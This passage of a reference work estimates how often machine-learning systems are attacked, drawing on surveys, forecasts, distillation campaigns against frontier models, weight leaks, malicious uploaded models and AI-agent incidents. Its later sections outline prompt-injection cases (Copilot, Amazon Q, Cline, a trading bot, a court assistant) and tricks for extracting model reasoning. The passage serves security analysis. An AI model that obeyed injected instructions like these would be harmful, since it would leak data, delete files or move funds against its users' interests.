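Neither company size nor the respondent's knowledge of security correlated significantly with how much outsiders could access. If large companies don't open their models to outsiders more than small ones do, that may be another reason why size didn't predict exposure in the earlier survey.

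### More recent surveys

*Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, February 2026) reports survey answers from 12 professionals and 15 students. Five of the professionals had come across security vulnerabilities in machine learning projects, though not necessarily attacks. Of the eight who had worked with neural networks, five thought poisoning best described the likely attack. The researchers recruited some of the professionals at a 2023 conference, so their answers may be much older than the paper. The students answered different questions, mainly about whether hacking exercises are a good way to learn the subject, so the two groups' experience of attacks can't be compared.

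Larger surveys of businesses have other weaknesses. The *GenAI Incident Response guide* (2025) from OWASP, which publishes security advice, cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than half of organisations were working to reduce the security risks of generative AI, but this figure only measures preparation, not attacks.

Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, did ask about incidents, and 41% of the organisations it surveyed had experienced an AI security incident, according to VentureBeat's *Adversarial attacks on AI models are rising*. This is more than twice the 17.3% that Grosse and colleagues found among practitioners, but Gartner's figure covers a wider range of events. In 60% of the incidents, someone inside the organisation had compromised data, and 27% were malicious attacks on AI infrastructure. If each organisation had one incident, about 11% of those surveyed had suffered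 a malicious attack, though some of these may have been ordinary cyberattacks.

### Gartner's 30% forecast

Gartner also forecast that "through 2022, 30% of all AI cyberattacks" would use poisoned training data, model theft or adversarial examples, according to BMC, a software company. G5 Cyber Security's *New Framework Released to Protect Machine Learning Systems From Adversarial Attacks* reports that by October 2020 Microsoft was citing the forecast in support of a new security framework.

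Later versions of the forecast were less precise. Hiter (2021), in *What Is Adversarial Machine Learning?*, made the much bolder claim that 30% of all cyberattacks would involve such methods by 2022. Dash (2023), in *How Common are Adversarial Attacks on AI?*, a post by a company that sells AI security products, kept the narrower wording but omitted the date, even though 2022 was already over. VentureBeat's article also omits the date, so readers could mistake an expired forecast for a new one.

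The bolder version was almost certainly wrong, because it would have required attacks on machine learning to be nearly half as common as all other cyberattacks combined. In the 2022 survey, only 3.6% of people who worked with machine learning every day described such an attack, and they reported ordinary attacks more often, even on their AI systems. *When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with new cases and collected only 32 AI security incidents, many of which came from neglecting ordinary security practice.

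The narrower version is harder to judge, because nobody has a full count of "AI cyberattacks" and the phrase could also cover attacks that use AI. The 2022 survey gives a very rough estimate. Without the vague replies, five of 15 cases, or 33%, were attacks on machine learning. If the vague replies are counted as something else and the two doubtful vehicle cases are removed, the share is three in 24, or 12.5%. The forecast of 30% falls within this range, but there are too few cases to confirm or refute it.

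Gartner (2026) now expects that by 2029 more than half of successful cyberattacks on AI agents will exploit weak access controls and prompt injection. This forecast will also be hard to check. Weak access control is an ordinary security problem, so if the forecast covers attacks of either kind, it could come true even if prompt injection remained rare.

### Unnoticed attacks, faults and fear

Survey respondents can report only the attacks that somebody noticed. The 3.6% of practitioners who described an attack on their models in 2022 would imply a true figure of about 7% if practitioners notice half of these attacks, or 36% if they notice one in ten. Successful evasion is especially easy to miss because the attacker's input passes as a normal one.

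In the 2023 survey, researchers asked practitioners to rate from 1 to 100 how likely they were to notice an attack. The answers were spread around 50 in a way that suggested guessing, and the researchers left them out of the analysis. It is therefore unclear how much the reported figures should be adjusted for attacks that went unnoticed.

Respondents may also confuse attacks with faults. In the 2022 survey, one respondent described something like poisoning, in which a very common family of malware had distorted a model's training data, but the cause turned out to be a badly configured filter. Other respondents saw evasion as a flaw in the model rather than a security matter, so they might not have reported a real case.

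A shared definition would help only if it separated attacks from accidents. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) defines an AI security incident as an event that affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and causes one of several kinds of harm. The presence of an attacker is meant to distinguish these incidents from unethical uses of AI, but the definition doesn't mention an attacker. A vehicle that misread a sign by accident and injured someone could therefore qualify. A thief's failed attempt to evade a fraud model would not qualify because it caused no harm, even though attack likelihood is a measure of such attempts.

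Practitioners' fears are a poor guide to what they have experienced. In the 2022 survey, respondents who had studied attacks on machine learning worried more about each real attack than other respondents did, but had seen almost the same number of circumventions (an average of 0.52 each, against 0.49). People in IT security worried more than the rest about backdoors, evasion and membership inference, but reported no more circumventions. The survey also included an attack that the researchers had made up, in which a pattern in the training data deletes the model. Respondents were much less worried about it than about the real attacks, but some still reported high concern.

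## Reported attacks on companies that develop and distribute AI models

Raff and colleagues doubt that stealing a model usually makes sense. The theft takes time and money, the thief may face a lawsuit, and the copy is at best as good as the original, so the thief stays behind the victim. They think most thieves would do better to build a model themselves, and point out that open-source developers took about a year to reproduce much of the capability of a language model that OpenAI had licensed to Microsoft. In their translation example, copying a service with over 100 languages would mean repeating the attack more than 5,000 times.

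The paper came out in 2025. In February 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, three leading developers of language models, each reported that others were trying to copy their models by distillation.

### The distillation campaigns

Google identified more than 100,000 prompts in a campaign to make its Gemini model write out its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. The prompts covered many kinds of tasks and included an instruction to reason in the user's own language. Google therefore thinks the attackers wanted to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. A language model handles many languages and tasks through one interface, so these attackers didn't have to start again for each language, as the thief in the translation example would. Google says it recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

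In a memo to the US House of Representatives' committee on China, OpenAI accused the Chinese developer DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American models and of using new methods to disguise its requests (Taipei Times, 2026). Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* quotes OpenAI's claim that Chinese companies used to collect a model's reasoning and train on it, but now also generate artificial training data, clean it on a large scale and train their models to prefer the better answers.

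The most detailed account was Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). The company attributed over 150,000 exchanges with its Claude models to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax, an exchange being a prompt and the response to it. That makes more than 16 million exchanges, which came through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The campaigns worked roughly like this:

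1. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that run large networks of fake accounts. One network managed more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.
2. The companies sent many variations of the same prompt, each aimed at a narrow ability such as coding or the use of software tools. Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind an answer, and others asked it to grade answers.
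3. They used the responses as examples for their own models to imitate, or used the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well.

By September the reported numbers were much larger. The later figures below come from Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), except Alibaba's, which comes from a summary of that report in Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026).

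| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | not named | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
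| MiniMax | over 13 million | none given | |

Anthropic had already accused Alibaba in a letter to two US senators on 10 June. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, the letter cited 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, or about 640,000 a day. If the two counts are consistent, at least 122 million more exchanges followed by the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either the accusation did not slow the campaign, or Anthropic later found exchanges it had missed.

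Some companies also found ways to get Claude's answers without writing the prompts. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, and Moonshot gave customers the answers as if its own Kimi model had written them. Xiaomi replayed its users' coding sessions through Claude. MiniMax set up a shell company that sells access to American models, apparently to record what the users and the models write. SenseTime, another Chinese company that Anthropic named, bought transcripts containing Claude's answers from data vendors and could use them for training.

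In September, three US security agencies added their own accusations in an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. Five of the six companies also appear in Anthropic's September report.

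### What copying costs and what it saves

If each of the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report produced 2,000 tokens of output, at $15 per million tokens, each would cost 3 cents and all of them would cost $480,000. At 3 cents each, Google's 100,000 prompts would cost $3,000 and Alibaba's 151 million exchanges about $4.5 million.

Developing a leading model costs far more than the $480,000 for the 16 million exchanges. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million, so $480,000 is less than 0.5% of that. It is about 9% of the $5.6 million that DeepSeek gave as the cost of training its V3 model, but DeepSeek's figure covers only the final training run. The NSA, CISA and FBI call the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data that DeepSeek obtained by distillation.

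However, a company that buys the outputs still has to build and train a model, so it gains only the part of the development cost that the outputs save. If developing a model independently would cost $100 million, distillation pays for itself once it saves about 0.5% of that. A 10% saving would be $10 million, roughly 20 times what the company paid for the outputs. The agencies believe that distillation makes development significantly faster and cheaper, but the saving is hard to estimate from outside the company.

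The cost estimate could also be wrong in either direction. It ignores the prompts, which may include a lot of existing code in coding tasks. If each prompt contained 10,000 tokens at $3 per million, the total would double. CNN Chile's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de copiar su inteligencia artificial* reports that Anthropic later said it had turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers. At 2,000 tokens each, the exchanges in the September column would total about 0.4 trillion. The two figures don't cover the same traffic, but they suggest that 2,000 is too low.

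However, distillers may pay much less than the list price. The agencies say that distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among many developers, and Anthropic says that the reseller networks use stolen payment methods. Collecting the data can even be profitable. MiniMax's shell company keeps its users' transcripts, and it makes a profit if it charges those users more than it pays for access. When Moonshot answered a paying customer's request by forwarding it to Claude, it could also use the answer as training data.

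The premise that building a model costs about the same as copying one fails for frontier developers. Raff and colleagues also treat copying and building as alternatives, whereas these companies use copied outputs to help build their own models.

Their other premise, that a copy lags behind the original, is still roughly true but matters less than they assume. The lag can be short: when Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can also copy the best abilities of several companies' models. And a copy can be profitable without being the best model, since its owner can charge less for it or sell it where the original isn't on sale. Anthropic stays out of China, for example, so Chinese companies don't have to compete with Claude there.

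The original argument still holds for most other models. Raff and colleagues put the cost of training a conventional model at no more than $100,000. If a competitor of the bank's software supplier could train its own fraud model for $70,000, and copying the supplier's model saved half of that, the competitor would gain $35,000 before paying for queries and staff. A 5% chance of losing a $1 million lawsuit is an expected loss of $50,000, which would outweigh the gain. Each query also yields less, because a fraud model returns a single score, while a language model may return pages of worked reasoning that another model can learn from directly.

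The expected penalty also differs between companies. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, notes that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation, and a company in China has little to fear from an American court. It mostly risks losing its accounts, which it can replace. A US company that copied a rival's model could lose much more. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a claim by authors over its use of their books (Fortune, 2026). That case concerned copyright, and nobody knows whether a court would treat distillation as severely. But if a company stood to gain $10 million from distillation, even a 0.7% chance of a $1.5 billion penalty would make the expected penalty larger than the gain.

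### How reliable the accusations are

Nearly all the published figures come from companies with an interest in the result. In the post that accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Anthropic also argued that their campaigns strengthen the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China, which would hold back its competitors there. Ars Technica's *Attackers prompted Gemini over 100,000 times while trying to clone it* (2026) describes Google's report as a self-assessment that casts the company as both victim and hero. However, reporting attacks can also hurt these companies. Osmonbekov points out that it is awkward for Anthropic to admit that rivals can cheaply copy its main product while it is preparing to sell shares.

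China rejects the accusations and has threatened countermeasures if the United States uses them to hold back Chinese AI, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Kobie's *What is AI distillation?* (2026) reports a Chinese counter-accusation that American firms have distilled Chinese models. Tom's Hardware gives a possible example, citing a newspaper report that the US company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some early training data for its Inkling model. Moonshot publishes Kimi's weights for anyone to download, so it may have permitted this use.

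Anthropic bases its attributions on IP addresses, payment methods, and the timing and metadata of requests. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers, matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff, and checked the timing of MiniMax's campaign against the company's published plans. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. This is the right sort of evidence, but Anthropic describes it without publishing it, so outsiders can't check the attributions.

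The agencies' advisory would be useful as independent confirmation, but some of its details are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 first came out. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 for a later version of one of its models, but then the advisory's dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot also includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download, so Moonshot would not have needed fake accounts or proxies to use it.

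People also disagree about what counts as illicit. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper ones. Anthropic gives an example in which a distiller asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, and admits that the prompt looks harmless on its own. The distillation becomes apparent only when similar prompts recur across hundreds of accounts. Computer Weekly points out that the accusers face widespread accusations of training on other people's work without permission. Critics can reasonably call this hypocritical, but it doesn't bear on whether the campaigns happened.

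The totals may also include some ordinary use. According to Infobae, Alibaba used Claude for research and to build internal software, as well as for distillation. Evading a regional ban to get help with programming breaks Anthropic's rules, but it doesn't copy the model.

These doubts barely change the estimate of attack likelihood. Even if Anthropic overstated its September figures tenfold, the five companies with a reported count would still have made about 19 million exchanges. Google and OpenAI report similar attempts, so the developer of a leading language model should regard distillation as almost certain in any given year. According to SecurityBrief UK, Google sees the risk as concentrated among model developers and firms that offer AI as a service.

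The accusers' claims about how much the distillers benefited are harder to accept. The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. But the number of exchanges doesn't measure how much distillation improved the resulting models. In an April 2026 memo described by ASIS International, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, wrote more cautiously that distilled models appear to perform comparably on select benchmarks.

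### Making the copied answers worth less

The agencies advise developers to "attenuate the payoffs" by changing their responses to suspected distillers. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), a developer can limit the depth of the reasoning, reach correct answers in different ways, or make the style inconsistent. It can also switch the suspect to a weaker model without telling them. These changes reduce the gain G in the payoff formula, whereas banning accounts raises the cost C.

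Suppose a distiller pays 3 cents for an exchange that is worth 10 cents as training data. The accounts in Anthropic's February report made about 670 exchanges each. If a new account costs $5, banning every account after 670 exchanges adds less than 1 cent to the cost of each exchange, and the distiller still makes more than 6 cents. The developer would have to ban each account after about 70 exchanges to remove the profit. If the developer instead reduces the value of each response to 2 cents, the distiller loses 1 cent on every exchange and may not notice for some time.

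Secrecy matters because a distiller who is banned knows to open another account. If distillers don't know which responses are poor, they have to test them all or risk training on bad data. The agencies report that some companies already run quality checks to detect such countermeasures, so part of the benefit is the expense of those checks to the distiller.

Zhipu's behaviour shows that a distiller may switch targets when one becomes less rewarding. Before releasing its GLM-5.3 model, the company tried to copy the cybersecurity abilities of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic reports that its safeguards made the results worse, and that Zhipu's staff then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards to be weaker. According to CNN Chile, a US government centre later rated GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model with the strongest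 cyber capabilities released so far, so although the safeguards protected Fable, they may have done little to stop Zhipu from getting the abilities it wanted.

In October Anthropic reported that new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extracted to between a tenth and a hundredth of the previous level (*New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, The Straits Times). One measure stops new accounts from editing the conversation before Claude's reasoning, a common way of making Claude reveal it. Since 24 September Anthropic has also charged for some of the requests it blocks, so that failed attempts cost the distiller money. Before this, distillers could experiment widely, and one laboratory tried 12,000 requests, each with a different trick.

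The reported drop covers only extraction that Anthropic could detect on its own platform. Distillers also use other companies' cloud services, and if one found a method that Anthropic couldn't detect, the measured extraction would fall even though the distiller was still extracting. Anthropic expects its contest with distillers to continue and admits that it hasn't yet seen a very sophisticated and persistent attempt to get past the new defences.

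The defences also harm honest customers. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but that could still mean up to a million in every billion. Customers can complain about a blocked request, but if they are given a weaker model without being told, they may never learn why the answers got worse.

Giving suspected distillers poorer answers also doesn't affect the transcripts that resellers collect from genuine users, who still receive normal answers. Tom's Hardware considers the trade in these transcripts much harder to stop than direct attacks. The transcripts are less useful for copying a particular ability because the buyer can't choose the questions. But if direct distillation becomes unprofitable, more companies will probably buy them.

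### Stolen weights

A model's weights are the parameters it learned in training, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's involvement. Stealing them is an ordinary attack, because the methods that work for a customer list, such as using a stolen password or bribing an employee, also work for weights. However, the thief can then use the weights to compute the model's gradients and develop evasion attacks from them.

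The best-known leaks of model weights happened without a break-in. In March 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing its LLaMA model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked an older model. Both leaks made the files free to everyone, so money was probably not the motive. A competitor or government that stole weights would have good reason to keep the theft secret, so public cases are a poor guide to how often weights are stolen.

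Whether stealing a model's weights is worthwhile depends partly on how well distillation works. Suppose an exact copy of a model is worth $50 million to a rival, and trying to steal the weights costs $1 million and has a 5% chance of success. If the rival already has a distilled copy worth $30 million, a successful theft would add only $20 million, so the expected gain of $1 million would just cover the cost. If better defences reduced the distilled copy's value to $1 million, the expected profit would rise to about $1.45 million. A developer that blocks distillation may therefore need to guard its weights more closely.

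Carelessness can expose valuable files without any attack. Raff and colleagues describe a facial recognition company whose badly configured web service left its training data and code open to anyone. They recommend keeping the original data on a system with no internet connection and putting hidden marks in the working copy, so that the owner can recognise the data if someone else uses it. This would make a thief more likely to be caught, at least if the thief used the data in a public product, but it wouldn't prevent the theft.

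### Malicious models on sharing sites

Hugging Face runs the largest site for sharing AI models, and anyone can upload one. In February 2024 the software security company JFrog reported finding about 100 models there that contained malicious code. One of them opened a connection through which an outsider could control the computer that loaded it, though JFrog thought researchers might have been responsible. Hiding code in a model file to take over a computer is an ordinary cyberattack. In July 2026 Hugging Face itself suffered an ordinary intrusion, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, traced to AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation.

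An attacker can also upload a model whose weights contain a backdoor, which is an attack on machine learning. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security demonstrated a similar attack. It edited an open-source language model to answer a particular question falsely but otherwise behave normally, and uploaded it under a name that closely resembled the original developer's.

Hidden code is usually more profitable for a thief than a backdoor. Suppose 1,000 people download a malicious model. If 2% of them have passwords or computing time worth $500 to the thief, hidden code earns $10,000, and it starts working as soon as they load the file. A backdoor earns nothing until somebody puts the model into a product that controls something valuable, and the thief finds that product and can send it the right input. If 1% of the downloaders use the model in a product and one in ten of those products is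 worth attacking, the thief has only one target and doesn't know where it is.

Scanners and safer file formats could change how hidden code compares with backdoors. Some newer formats store only the model's weights and can't carry code, so a site that required them would block attacks that hide code in model files. They wouldn't block a backdoor, because it is part of the weights. Most thieves would probably switch to malicious software packages, which work much like hidden code, rather than learn to plant backdoors. An attacker targeting a particular company's AI product would have more reason to learn.

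## Reported attacks on organisations that use AI

Most organisations that depend on machine learning use it for tasks such as checking identities, filtering email, approving payments or answering customers, and don't develop or share leading models. Public collections of AI failures are a natural place to look for attacks on these organisations. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched one, the AI Incident Database, in August 2022, only eight of its more than 1,600 reports matched their two search terms. The collections have since grown a great deal, but mostly with incidents other than attacks.

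### What the incident collections contain

The AI Incident Database gives each incident a number and attaches news reports about it. The numbers had reached 1,618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a regular summary on the database's site. The database gained 148 incidents between May and July. The largest groups were scams and impersonation (27) and political influence (25), and most of these involve people using AI to deceive other people. Another 18 concerned vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Only 11 came under AI agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse, and several of those were accidents or crimes in which AI was just a tool.

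At least four of the 148 (about 3%) describe someone who tried to deceive an AI system for gain. They involve a trading bot, a customer support bot, a court's AI assistant and an identity check.

The database's growth doesn't show that attacks are becoming more common. Reports of incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024, as Booth (2026) notes in TIME, but by then far more people were using AI and far more journalists were covering it. The count also depends on where the editors look. They added 109 incidents between February and April, when Atherton was searching Balkan news for cases that the database had missed, and the next batch contains a cluster from Kosovo for the same reason. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs.

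The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* sorts the database's incidents by type of risk and tags 51% as intentional. In one of its categories, 329 of the 426 incidents are fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, and the AI systems involved are most commonly used to make deepfake videos. The intentional incidents are therefore mostly attacks that use AI, rather than attacks on AI systems. The OECD's monitor, which draws on news articles, lists about 18,000 incidents and hazards, but its total isn't comparable because hazards are events that could have caused harm but didn't.

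MITRE ATLAS catalogues the techniques that attackers use against AI systems, with case studies of each. MITRE is an American non-profit that does research for the US government. The catalogue held 15 case studies in October 2021 (MITRE, 2021) and 33 by September 2025 (MITRE, *Updates*, 2025). EC-Council, a company that trains security staff, gives a more recent figure of 57. Much of the recent growth came from a project with companies such as Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) says that the project contributed more than 20 case studies and made it easier to submit new ones.

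Many of the case studies are experiments. Both of those that MITRE added in October 2021, on backdoors in mobile apps and on confusing antivirus models, came from researchers. Since September 2025 MITRE has labelled each technique by the evidence for it:

- "Feasible" means that it has worked in research.
- "Demonstrated" means that it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system.
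- "Realized" means that an attacker has used it in a real incident.

These labels help separate real attacks from experiments, but a technique counts as "realized" after a single incident. Some of the techniques are ordinary ones, such as stealing passwords, that have been used against an AI system.

### Six reasons for discounting a case

Raff and colleagues examined eight cases that others had described as real-world attacks, most of them from ATLAS. They give six reasons why such a case may say little about the risk to a company:

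1. The attacker could have reached the same goal in an easier way.
2. The attack wouldn't have given a real attacker what they wanted.
3. The defender could have largely prevented it with existing methods outside machine learning.
4. It happened only in an academic setting, with prepared data and no complete system.
5. Academics attacked a realistic or real system without malice, and it isn't clear who else would want to.
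6. Somebody found the weakness and told the victim, who responded. Criminals could have used it and had reason to, but nobody has confirmed that they did.

| Case | Reasons for discounting it | Did someone do it for gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance malware detector | Disclosed to the victim | Not confirmed |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Goal not met, disclosed to the victim | Not confirmed |
| Exposed data of a facial recognition company | Disclosed to the victim | Not confirmed |
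| Copied translation model | Goal not met, academic setting, no malice | No |
| Patch on a hat to prevent face recognition | Easier alternative, goal not met, academic setting | No |
| Sound that defeats a voice identity check | Goal not met, other defences, academic setting | No |
| Face check at a Chinese tax office | Other defences | Yes |
| Bing's alleged copying of Google's search results | None | Google said so, Microsoft denied it |

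At most two of the eight cases involved someone acting for gain. In the search case, Google presented evidence in 2011 that Microsoft was tracking people's searches and clicks in their browsers and using them to improve Bing's results. Raff and colleagues point out that neither company needed machine learning for this, and that it had little visible effect on Google's market share.

Not all six reasons bear on how likely attacks are. Attackers gain less from an attack if they have an easier alternative or if it doesn't achieve their goal, so these are reasons to expect few attacks. A case from an academic setting is poor evidence either way. Pointing out a better method the defender could have used is useful advice, but the attack was still real. The Chinese tax fraud, for example, happened even though a fingerprint check might have prevented it.

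Raff and colleagues also left out cases that relied on human effort alone. This excludes the kind of attack that people are most likely to make, because the phishing pages described earlier show that criminals prefer simple tricks, and most attacks on language models consist of a plain sentence. The choice made more sense when they first published the argument in 2023, before many companies had given language models access to money and code.

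### Security vendors

Malware authors and spammers have an obvious reason to evade the products that block them, and they can often buy those products. In 2019, researchers at the security company Skylight Cyber reverse-engineered Cylance's antivirus program, which used a machine learning model to classify files. To avoid blocking harmless files, the program had a list of features of trusted software. The researchers added text associated with these features to a sample of 384 malicious files, and the program accepted almost 90% of them.

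Raff and colleagues call this a rediscovery of the 2005 "good word" attack on spam filters, in which a spammer adds innocent words to a message. They regard a hardened model as one of the few workable defences here, because vendors sell antivirus programs to home users and anyone who installs one can study it indefinitely. The attack was also easy to repeat once somebody had found the right text.

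The payoff theory predicts attacks under these conditions, yet there is no confirmed case of a criminal using this one. One likely explanation is that malware authors already had packers, cheap tools that scramble a program's contents to hide what it does. Suppose an author wants to infect 1,000 computers, of which 50 run Cylance, and a packer gets 60% of files past any antivirus program. If attacking Cylance's model raised that to 90% on the 50 computers, the author would gain 15 infections. At $100 each, those would be worth $1,500, which would not pay for weeks of skilled work. But the author could have copied the published method instead of developing one, so Cylance had to fix the flaw quickly.

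Researchers noticed that Proofpoint, which sells email security, had a product that wrote information about its verdict into the emails it processed. They collected this information, used it to train a copy of the spam model, and used the copy to find words that would improve a message's score. Proofpoint replied that its system contains other layers that the researchers hadn't attacked. Raff and colleagues accept this and conclude that a spammer would probably still have failed.

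Both cases are strong evidence that the models were vulnerable, but only weak evidence of how likely such attacks are. The researchers' reward was reputation, which depends on publishing. A criminal would have kept the same method secret, and the victim would have seen only some malware or spam get through, which happens every day.

### Banks, identity checkers and public payers

The Chinese tax fraud is the clearest case of financial gain among the eight. A government office used face recognition to confirm the identity of people who issued invoices. The attackers turned photographs of other people into videos in which the faces moved as the check required, then issued invoices in those people's names. Raff and colleagues say the attackers obtained $77 million.

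The gang may have earned much less. Press reports on the prosecution in Shanghai gave a similar amount, about 500 million yuan, as the value printed on the false tax invoices, which other businesses can use to reduce their taxes. If the gang sold the invoices for 5% of their value, it earned less than $4 million. The government's loss depended on how much tax the buyers avoided. The fraud still fits the theory well, because the gang could reuse the same method with each new photograph, learned at once whether an attempt had worked, and had a ready market for the invoices.

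This was less clearly an attack on machine learning, because the same video might also have deceived an official watching it. An official who met applicants in person would have been much harder to fool, but that difference comes from the office's decision to move the check online rather than from its use of machine learning. Raff and colleagues recommend fingerprints, registration in person or a cryptographic key, none of which involves a better face recognition model.

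Criminals have since tried similar methods elsewhere. In 2024 the security company Group-IB reported more than 1,100 attempts to use AI-generated photographs to pass an Indonesian lender's identity check and take out loans in other people's names. The figure does not show how many attempts succeeded, and it comes from a company that sells fraud protection. In April 2026, according to the title of a case listed by Atherton, a gang in Ahmedabad, India, reportedly used deepfakes to change the mobile number linked to a businessman's record in Aadhaar, the national identity system. Whoever controls the linked number receives the one-time passwords sent to it, and could gain access to anything those passwords unlock.

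There is much less public evidence of attacks on bank fraud models like the one used as an example throughout this reference. Raff and colleagues list banks among the most likely targets because the potential reward is high, but none of their eight cases involves a bank's fraud model. That may be because such attacks are hard to recognise. An investigator can find and describe a deepfake, but a thief who imitates a cardholder's habits leaves only normal-looking payments. The bank records a loss to fraud and has no reason to record why the model missed it.

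### Organisations whose AI agents reach money, data or code

An AI agent that can make payments or publish software gives prompt injection a much larger payoff than a chatbot that only answers questions. The best-known cases of 2025 and 2026 include real thefts, failed attempts and researchers' demonstrations:

| Target and date | What happened | Gain to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, June 2025 | Researchers showed that an email could make the assistant leak internal data | None, a demonstration |
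| Amazon Q, July 2025 | An intruder added an instruction to delete users' files to a coding assistant | None known |
| Cline, February 2026 | An intruder obtained the credentials for publishing a coding agent | Control of one release |
| Grok-linked trading bot, May 2026 | A user reportedly got the bot to transfer tokens | $200,000 in tokens |
| Brazilian labour court, May 2026 | A petition contained hidden instructions for the court's AI assistant | None known, an attempt |
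| Meta's support bot, May 2026 | Attackers reportedly took over well-known Instagram accounts | The accounts |

The theft from the trading bot is the clearest of the reported thefts. According to the database entry that Atherton lists, a user of the social network X wrote the request in Morse code. Such a message takes a few minutes to write, and even a one in 1,000 chance of receiving $200,000 would be worth $200. Banks stop many frauds by reversing the transfer, but nobody can simply reverse a transfer of cryptocurrency. The tokens may have been worth less than $200,000, since selling a large amount of a little-traded token lowers its price.

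The Instagram case is harder to classify. Criminals have long taken over accounts by lying to human support staff, and if they told Meta's bot the same lies, this was an ordinary deception. It would count as an attack on machine learning if the bot accepted something that a trained employee would have refused. In either case, replacing staff with a bot may have made the attack more attractive, because an attacker can try hundreds of times without making anyone suspicious.

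Cline, which makes a coding agent of the same name, used another AI agent to sort bug reports, which anyone could submit. In February 2026 a security researcher published a way to take control of this agent by putting an instruction in a report's title, and then reach the credentials that Cline used to publish its software. About a week later an intruder with such credentials published an unauthorised version of the software, which people downloaded about 4,000 times before Cline withdrew it. This version installed OpenClaw, a different AI agent that isn't malicious in itself. The intruder could have gained far more than they apparently did by installing something that stole passwords. The case also shows how quickly a published demonstration can make a real attack easier.

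The Amazon case combined two kinds of attack. The first was an ordinary attack on a software supplier, in which the intruder got a change accepted into the public code of Amazon's coding assistant. The second was the change itself, an instruction to the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon distributed the change but said that no customer had lost anything. The intruder told journalists that the aim was to expose Amazon's poor security, so the motive seems to have been reputation or protest.

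In August 2025 thieves put malicious code into Nx, a popular set of programming tools. The code prompted any AI assistant on the victim's computer to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. Many people lost credentials, but the thieves were already running their own code on those computers and could have searched the files without the assistant. Counting this ordinary theft as prompt injection would exaggerate the damage that method has done.

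The Brazilian petition resembles the job applications that contain hidden instructions. A lawyer may gain a great deal from a favourable draft judgment, but has signed the petition and can lose the right to practise. Somebody noticed the hidden text in this case, but a court that doesn't look for it would not know about any others.

The company Aim Security found the flaw in Copilot, and Microsoft repaired it and said that no customers were affected. Demonstrations like this outnumber confirmed thefts, as one would expect when researchers have a reason to publish and thieves don't. Still, the thefts and takeovers of 2026 show that some attackers now find agents worth attacking. These attackers took cryptocurrency, social media accounts and publishing rights, all of which an outsider could reach through a bot open to the public.

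### Armed forces and governments

Raff and colleagues consider governments a special case because their opponents include other states, which have the resources to pursue many methods of attack at once. Armies have always tried to hide their equipment from the enemy, and they will have the same reason to hide it from the enemy's image recognition. They also don't need to make money from doing so.

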